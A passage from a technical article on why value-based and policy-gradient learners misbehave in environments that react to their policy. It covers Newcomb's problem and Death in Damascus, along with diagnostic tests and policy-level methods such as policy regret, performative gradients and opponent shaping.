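Here a′ is the next action used in the target, and the average is over the states and actions that the learner visits while training. If the training policy depends on the parameters, so does this average.

Lim and Lee (2025) prove in *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation* that a solution exists if the policies vary continuously with the parameters and each parameter's corrective effect on its own update outweighs the combined effect of the other parameters. If the training policy is fixed, the second condition guarantees a unique solution and ensures that Q-learning converges to it. Tabular learners meet this condition as long as they keep trying every action in every state. For other learners, a penalty on large parameters can enforce it, but the penalty also changes the solution.

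Epsilon-greedy action selection isn't continuous, so a solution may not exist even when the dominance condition holds. Lim and Lee's example has one state and two actions, with rewards of 0.5 and −0.78. The Q-values are 0.45θ and 0.79θ, with θ the only parameter, so the learner favours the first action when θ is negative and the second when θ is positive. If it explores rarely and favours the first action, it receives mostly positive rewards, so θ rises above zero and it favours the second. It then receives mostly negative rewards, and θ falls again. Each action looks worse than the other once the learner favours it, even though the reward for each action never changes.

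With these numbers, the equation has no solution if ε is below about 0.27, one if ε is between 0.27 and 0.73, and two if ε is higher. The last range is of little practical interest, because the learner would then take its favourite action less than half the time. A policy can settle on the right action even if its Q-values are badly wrong. At ε = 0.3, for example, the learner can settle on favouring the first action, which is correct, but its Q-value for that action is about −0.45, while the true value with γ = 0.99 is about 12.

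More exploration can also add a solution that Q-learning never reaches. In another one-state example, both rewards are negative, the features are 0.5 and 1, and γ is again 0.99. Once ε exceeds about 0.04, a second solution appears that favours the second action. If this action has the better reward, the new solution represents the optimal policy, but Q-learning moves away from it and settles on the first solution.

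### Smoothed and optimistic training

Sean Meyn and co-authors have studied whether a smoother training policy solves these problems. In *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026), the learner trains with a "tamed Gibbs" policy. With probability ε it draws an action from a fixed distribution, and otherwise it uses softmax with temperature

τ = √(1 + ‖θ‖²) / κ

where ‖θ‖ is the length of the parameter vector and κ is a constant. With κ = 20, the temperature is about 0.07 when ‖θ‖ is 1 and about 0.5 when it is 10. At a fixed temperature, large parameters would make softmax almost greedy. Raising the temperature along with the parameters prevents this.

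The training is optimistic, meaning it favours the actions that currently look best. Meyn's earlier work showed that if ε is small enough and κ large enough, the parameters stay bounded and the projected Bellman equation has a solution. Neither is guaranteed with a fixed training policy, because Q-learning's targets use the greedy action, which a fixed policy may rarely take. If that action has larger features than the actions in the training data, increasing the parameters can raise the targets faster than the Q-values. Mehta and Meyn give a one-parameter example in which the equation may then have no solution or two solutions, and the parameter can grow without limit.

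But optimistic training does not guarantee a unique solution. Mehta and Meyn prove that two stable solutions can exist even when the learner can represent the true Q-function. Their example has two states, two actions and γ = 0.75, and the learner minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. One feature is the true Q-function, and the other is the Q-function for a different set of costs. With κ = 20 and ε = 0.001, one stable solution is close to the correct answer, (1, 0), and the other is at about (0.008, 0.994).

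The second solution also has accurate values on the visited path. Its greedy policy uses only two of the four state–action pairs, and the false costs of both equal their true costs. An action that the policy avoids has a false cost of 4.49 but a true cost of 1.03, which makes the learner less likely to try it. The policy's discounted cost from the first state is about 6.6, compared with 2.9 for the optimal policy.

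Mehta and Meyn ran 500 learners from a starting point chosen so that about half would reach each solution. They suggest training several times and keeping the policy that performs best. In the same example, when the training policy ignored the Q-values, the correct solution was the only one, and learners reached it from every start. They have no theory that explains this success, and they still advise against such policies in most cases.

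### Tests that separate the causes

The tests below are proposals based on the mechanisms above, not an established procedure. The simplest is to freeze the policy and record the average reward and the next states for each action. If these still change, something outside the learner is changing, perhaps an opponent still adjusting to the record of past actions. Stable results don't rule out a reactive environment, because a predictor adapts to the frozen policy at once.

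The tester should therefore freeze a second policy, repeat the measurements and then go back to the first. In Death in Damascus, going to Damascus would earn an average reward of 1 under a policy that goes there 90% of the time, 9 under a policy that goes there 10% of the time, and 1 again when the tester restores the first policy. An environment that only drifts over time would be unlikely to return to its earlier averages. If users or opponents adapt slowly, each phase must last long enough for them to adjust.

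Detecting a small reaction also takes a lot of data. If an action's reward is 0 or 10 with roughly equal probability, the agent must try it about 800 times under each policy before a difference of 0.5 in its average reward equals two standard errors. If the policy takes that action 10% of the time, each phase needs about 8,000 steps.

The tester must also distinguish states that the learner confuses. In Young and Sutton's first example, the next reward is −1 after B and 3 after E. If the tester records B and E as one state, as the learner does, that state's average reward jumps from −1 to 3 when the policy switches from left to right, and the environment seems to react.

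In a simulator, a tester can also hold the environment's response fixed and retrain. If Death keeps going to Damascus 90% of the time regardless of what the traveller does, the traveller soon settles on Aleppo. The learner must still choose its own actions during this test, because retraining on a fixed set of recordings would remove both the environment's reaction and the policy's influence on which states dominate the data.

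Holding the environment's response fixed is harder outside a simulator, but the trial of the timid car came close to doing this because other drivers reacted the same way to both of its driving styles.

Another test is to replace the approximator with a table in a small copy of the problem that preserves the environment's reaction. With enough exploration and suitable step sizes, tabular Q-learning converges in a fixed environment, so Q-values that keep oscillating would point to the environment's reaction as the cause. The Q-values are more informative than the policy, which can also flip between two equally good actions. The table needs a separate entry for every true state, because merging states would reintroduce approximation.

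The last two tests are most useful together. If the original learner oscillates but a learner with a table and a fixed response settles, then testing a table with a reacting environment and an approximator with a fixed response helps narrow down the cause.

| Approximator, response held fixed | Table, environment free to react | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Settles | Oscillates | The environment's reaction is enough by itself |
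| Oscillates | Settles | The approximation is enough by itself |
| Oscillates | Oscillates | Either is enough by itself |
| Settles | Settles | The oscillation needs both |

If the table learner with a fixed response oscillates too, the tester should first check the step size and the exploration.

A learner that has settled on a poor policy shows no oscillation to examine. The tester can instead make it occasionally take an action it neglects, leave the rest of its policy unchanged, and compare that action's average return with its Q-value. In Young and Sutton's third example, a learner that always goes left values going right at −1, but each attempt brings 2, so the Q-value is wrong. In Newcomb's problem, a learner that has settled on two-boxing can pass this test, because occasional one-boxing brings 5 less than two-boxing.

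## Learning the value of whole policies

When a Q-learner settles on two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, its Q-values are correct for the predictor's current response, but they leave out how that response would change if the policy changed. A learner that estimates the value of whole policies can account for this, but it needs much more data.

### The action term and the response term

In a one-state problem with two actions, let p be the probability of the first action, and let r₁(p) and r₂(p) be the mean rewards. The policy's average reward is V(p) = p · r₁(p) + (1 − p) · r₂(p), and the product rule splits its slope into two parts:

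V′(p) = [r₁(p) − r₂(p)] + [p · r₁′(p) + (1 − p) · r₂′(p)]

The first bracket is the action term, which compares the two actions while the environment's response stays fixed. The second is the response term, which adds up how much each action's reward changes as the environment reacts, weighted by how often the policy takes that action.

In Newcomb's problem, the action term is always −5. Both payoffs rise by 10 as p goes from 0 to 1, so the response term is +10 and the true slope is +5. A value-based learner follows only the action term, so it lowers p even though raising p would increase the expected payoff.

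| Problem | Action term | Response term | Full slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | −5 | 10 | 5 |
| Death in Damascus | 10 − 20p | 10 − 20p | 20 − 40p |
| Coordination game where B against A earns 1.5 | 1.5p − 1 | 1.5p + 0.5 | 3p − 0.5 |
| Steep penalties away from an even mix | 1 | 100 − 200p | 101 − 200p |

In Death in Damascus the two terms are equal, so a learner that ignores one still moves in the right direction, which is why the ratifiable policy there is also the best one. In the coordination game, the action term and the full slope have opposite signs when p is between 1/6 and 2/3. From an even mix, following the action term leads to always B, which earns 1, while following the full slope leads to always A, which earns 2. But when p is below 1/6, the full slope also leads towards B, so a learner that follows it can still end up at the lower of two peaks.

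With several states, the two terms can arise in different states. Suppose the car that alternates between junctions A and B insists on its right of way at A with probability x. Insisting lowers the reward by 1 at each visit to A, and the discounted number of visits to A is about 5.26, so the action term is about −5.3. But increasing x also raises the reward at B by ten times the increase in x, and the discounted number of visits to B is about 4.74, so the response term is about +47.4.

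### Why ordinary policy gradients have the same fault

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly and don't need Q-values to choose actions. In the simplest version, the learner takes an action a, receives a reward r and changes its parameter θ by α · r · d ln π(a)/dθ, which makes well-rewarded actions more likely.

Suppose a learner in Newcomb's problem one-boxes with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The derivative of ln π(a) is 1 − p after one-boxing and −p after two-boxing, so the average change in θ is

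α · [p · 10p · (1 − p) − (1 − p) · (5 + 10p) · p] = −5α · p(1 − p)

The slope of the average reward with respect to θ is +5p(1 − p), which has the same size as the slope the learner follows but the opposite sign. At p = 0.9, the learner follows −0.45 when the true slope is +0.45. The two differ because the learner's update multiplies each reward by the change in the action's probability but leaves out the change in the reward itself. The learner therefore drifts to two-boxing, as a Q-learner does.

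Mandal proves a more general version of this. A policy is locally stable exactly when no small change would improve it in the environment it produced, with that environment held fixed. Ordinary policy-gradient methods stop at such policies, which may not be optimal once the environment's response is taken into account.

### Scoring policies in blocks

The most direct remedy is to follow one policy for a block of time and credit the average reward to that policy instead of to its actions. In Newcomb's problem, policies that one-box with probability 0, 0.5 and 1 earn average rewards of 5, 7.5 and 10, so the learner chooses to always one-box.

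Unlike Q-learning, this approach credits rewards to the whole policy rather than to individual actions. A Q-learner that one-boxes 90% of the time receives 14 on average when it tries two-boxing, whereas a learner that commits to two-boxing for a whole block receives 5.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, considers an agent that faces a series of Newcomb-like problems and repeats choices that were followed by high rewards in similar problems. He shows that this agent ends up following evidential decision theory, which ranks each option by the reward the agent should expect given that it chooses that option. Bell and colleagues point out that results of this kind concern learners that assign values to what they choose, whereas a value-based learner chooses a policy but assigns values to actions.

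Evolutionary selection can also score policies as a whole. Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, model a population in which one type takes its own predictability into account and one-boxes, while another ignores it and two-boxes. Predictors can see which type they face. Selection acts on each type's total payoff, which includes the effect of the predictors' response, and favours the one-boxers. The individuals don't learn, so the model supports scoring whole policies but gives little evidence about how fast a single learner could do it.

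### Policy regret

Regret measures how much more reward a learner would have received by following some fixed alternative. The usual definition changes the learner's actions but keeps the environment's past behaviour the same. In 2012, Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed "policy regret", which compares the learner's reward with what the alternative would have received if the environment had responded to it from the start.

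Suppose a learner two-boxes for 1,000 rounds and earns 5,000. The opaque box was always empty, so one-boxing against the same predictions would have earned nothing, and the ordinary regret is zero. Constant one-boxing would have earned 10,000 from a predictor that responded to it, so the policy regret is 5,000. A learner that always one-boxes has an ordinary regret of 5,000, because the box was full every time, and a policy regret of zero. An algorithm that guarantees low ordinary regret can therefore guarantee the worse outcome. Mandal's test for global stability has the same limitation, because its alternative policy "does not receive its own performative effect".

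Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that no learner can keep policy regret low against every environment. For example, the environment might give a reward of 1 forever after one first move and 0 forever after the other, and the learner cannot undo a wrong first move. If rewards depend only on a fixed number of recent rounds, the learner can keep policy regret low by dividing the rounds into blocks and repeating one action throughout each block. Only the first few rounds of a block then reflect the previous action. Learning in blocks is slower, so a method whose ordinary regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds gets a policy regret that grows like the 2/3 power. Over a million rounds, leaving out constants, that is a regret of 10,000 instead of 1,000.

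### Predicting the value of an untried policy

Using blocks wastes data if the learner scores every policy separately, because similar policies usually earn similar rewards. Policy evaluation networks, which Jean Harb and colleagues introduced in 2020, predict a policy's expected return from its outputs in a set of probe states. After training on many policies, the network can estimate which small change to a policy would raise its return. Parameter-based value functions, from Francesco Faccio, Louis Kirsch and Jürgen Schmidhuber, instead take the policy's parameters as an input.

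Researchers developed methods for learning the value of whole policies with fixed environments in mind. Bell and colleagues note that learning these values would in principle avoid the problems that value-based learners have in reactive environments, but they leave open how practical it is. In Newcomb's problem, a straight line through the scores for one-boxing with probability 0 and 0.5 correctly predicts 10 for always one-boxing. In Death in Damascus, policies that choose Damascus with probability 0, 0.1 and 0.2 earn 0, 1.8 and 3.2, and a straight line through these scores predicts about 16 for always going there, which actually earns 0. Such predictions are reliable only near policies the learner has tried, unless it knows the form of the environment's response to the policy.

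Another approach is to model the environment's response. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, describes a method that deploys exploratory models, uses the results to estimate how the data depend on the deployed model, and then calculates the best model. The review reports that this speeds up convergence to the optimal model even when the assumed form of the response is partly wrong.

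### Algorithms for performatively optimal policies

Chen and Huang estimate the full gradient without modelling the response. Each iteration of their algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw many small random changes to the policy that leave the probabilities in each state adding up to 1.
2. For each change, deploy the policy once with the change added and once with it subtracted, and estimate the value of both.
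3. Average the changes, weighted by these differences in value, to estimate the gradient.
4. In each state, shift some probability towards the action with the highest gradient, while keeping every action above a minimum probability.

Starting from an even mix in Newcomb's problem, the learner might deploy p = 0.6 and p = 0.4. These policies earn 8 and 7, so the estimated slope is (8 − 7)/(0.6 − 0.4) = 5. This estimate includes the response term because the predictor has responded to both policies.

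The algorithm maximises reward plus an entropy bonus of strength λ, as softmax does at temperature λ, but it adds the bonus to the full value of the policy. With λ = 1 in Newcomb's problem, the best policy one-boxes with probability 0.993, whereas a softmax learner at temperature 1 does so with probability 0.007.

Chen and Huang prove that the algorithm gets within ε of the best value under three assumptions about the environment. Rewards and transitions must not be too sensitive to the policy, their reaction to it must change smoothly, and every policy must visit every state often enough. The bonus must also outweigh the environment's reaction. The coordination game in the table shows why. Without a bonus, its average reward has a peak at each end. The lower peak disappears once λ exceeds about 0.12. At λ = 0.5, the learner ends up choosing A with probability 0.993 and earning about 1.98,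 wherever it starts.

In Newcomb's problem, any positive λ leaves a single peak, but the theorem's general condition requires a λ of about 57 on the same reward scale. With that λ, the policy would one-box only 52% of the time and earn 7.6.

The number of policy evaluations grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error ε takes 16 times as many evaluations. Each evaluation must also be four times as accurate. If an evaluation's error is inversely proportional to the square root of its sample size, each one needs 16 times as many samples, so the total data increases 256-fold.

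Chen and Huang tested the algorithm in a simulation with five states and four actions, where the reward for an action equals the probability with which the policy takes it. Repeated retraining stayed at the uniform policy it started from, which is stable but earns only 0.25 per step, while a deterministic policy would earn 1. The new algorithm improved steadily, but it used about 800,000 policy evaluations, all computed exactly. The test shows that retraining can get stuck at a stable policy with low reward, but not that the algorithm would work with noisy data from real deployments.

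*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) instead adds the missing terms to the policy gradient. One is the average change in the rewards as the policy changes. The other is the average change in the log transition probabilities, multiplied by its effect on later rewards. To calculate these terms, the learner needs a differentiable model of the environment's response. In the paper's bank example, the learner must know how the approval rate shifts the population's credit scores.

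The method's convergence theorem allows a remaining error of 1/(1 − γ) on top of ε. With γ = 0.9, this extra error is 10, which is the highest value any policy can have if rewards are at most 1. The evidence for the method therefore comes mostly from experiments in simulated environments, where it earned significantly more reward than two retraining methods.

### Anticipating an opponent's next update

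If the environment is another learner, the response term can come from that learner's learning rule. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), Jakob Foerster and colleagues let a learner calculate how its policy will affect the opponent's next update, and how that update will affect its own reward.

Suppose two separate learners play the coordination game from the table, and both start with an even mix. The first learner's action term is −0.25, so an ordinary learner would shift towards B. Suppose also that the opponent follows its own gradient with a step size of 0.2. If the first learner raises its probability of A by one unit, the opponent's next probability of A rises by 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. A one-unit rise in the opponent's probability of A raises the first learner's expected payoff by 1.25, so the correction is 0.3 × 1.25 = 0.375. Adding this to the action term gives +0.125,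 so the first learner shifts towards A. If the opponent's step size were below about 0.13, the correction would be too small to change the direction.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Foerster and colleagues found that two such learners tended to adopt tit-for-tat and cooperate, while ordinary policy-gradient learners mostly defected. But the calculation requires the opponent's payoffs, policy and step size, or good estimates of them, and it predicts only one update ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removes both restrictions by treating the opponent's whole learning process as one long episode and learning which behaviour yields the highest total payoff over it. This again scores policies in blocks, each long enough for the opponent to learn.

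### The infra-Bayesian experiments

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents that can't describe their environment exactly. Unlike an ordinary Bayesian agent, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis, an infra-Bayesian agent may leave some hypotheses without probabilities. It judges each policy by its expected reward under the worst of these hypotheses. Because the hypotheses can depend on the policy, the agent can represent a predictor directly.

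Aryal and colleagues tested an implementation on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 only if the predictor expects one-boxing. If the policy one-boxes with probability p, a predictor with accuracy q reads the policy and expects one-boxing with probability p(2q − 1) + 1 − q. The action term is −1 and the response term is 10(2q − 1), so one-boxing is better when q is above 0.55. At each step, the agent calculated the value of every policy on a grid, picked the best one and drew an action from it. In averages over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, the agent one-boxed above the threshold, two-boxed below it and earned the highest possible reward.

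The agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Because the environment was fully known, the worst case also hardly matters. The researchers ran no other agent on this problem for comparison and only argue that a causal decision theorist would two-box. The agent seems to have succeeded because it compared policies instead of actions, and an ordinary expected-value calculation over the same grid would do that just as well.

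They did compare the agent with Bayesian learners on problems in which the environment doesn't react to the policy. In one, the agent chooses between two arms, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and another that does so with probability 0.7. In risky worlds, the better arm occasionally causes a catastrophe, a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but a greedy Bayesian agent assumed that only 1% were, it suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. With a correct prior, the Bayesian agent did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a greedy Bayesian agent with a correct prior.

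The experiments show that worst-case reasoning protects an agent against a badly wrong prior but makes it do worse in safe worlds. They also show that an agent with a correct model of a predictor can act on that model. They don't test whether an agent can learn how an environment responds, and the implementation covers only problems with one state, a finite number of outcomes and few hypotheses.

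### What policy-level evaluation costs

The number of policies grows much faster than the number of Q-values. With 20 states and four actions, a Q-table has 80 entries, but there are about a trillion deterministic policies. Gradient methods avoid trying them all, but they may stop at a local peak. A designer can also restrict the search. Bell and colleagues expect most real environments to react to the policy only in part, since most of what happens around a car depends on its actions alone. A company could use Q-learning for the parts that don't react to the policy and compare whole policies only across one setting, such as how assertively the car drives at junctions.

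Noise is a bigger problem when comparing whole policies than when comparing actions. Near an even mix in Newcomb's problem, the gap of 5 between the two actions equals two standard errors after eight tries of each. To measure the difference between the policies p = 0.6 and p = 0.4 equally well, the learner needs about 240 steps under each, and for p = 0.51 and p = 0.49 it needs about 25,000. Larger changes in policy are easier to measure, but they approximate the slope less closely, and in traffic they require the learner to drive noticeably differently.

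The learner also has to wait for the environment to respond. Suppose the predictor's estimate of p moves halfway towards the true value after each round, and the learner alternates between blocks of constant one-boxing and constant two-boxing. Each block starts with an estimate left over from the other policy, which raises two-boxing's score and lowers one-boxing's. With blocks of seven rounds, one-boxing scores 7.2 and two-boxing 7.8, so the learner picks the wrong policy. With blocks of 20 rounds, one-boxing scores 9 and two-boxing 6. If the learner also ignores the first seven rounds of each block, the scores are very close to the correct values of 10 and 5.

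All these methods assume that a policy will get roughly the same response the next time the learner uses it. If the environment also changes for other reasons, old scores go out of date. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies this case for prediction models and shows that methods which perturb the deployed model can still have regret guarantees relative to an optimum that moves over time. Some responses can't be repeated. For example, drivers who have learned that a make of car gives way may go on cutting in front of it after the company has released a more assertive version.

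The tests can also change the response they are supposed to measure. If the predictor can't tell which block the learner is in and responds to the learner's average behaviour, it fills the opaque box half the time in every block. One-boxing then scores 5 on average and two-boxing scores 10. The hypothetical trial of the timid car had this flaw, because other drivers could not tell which style the car was using.
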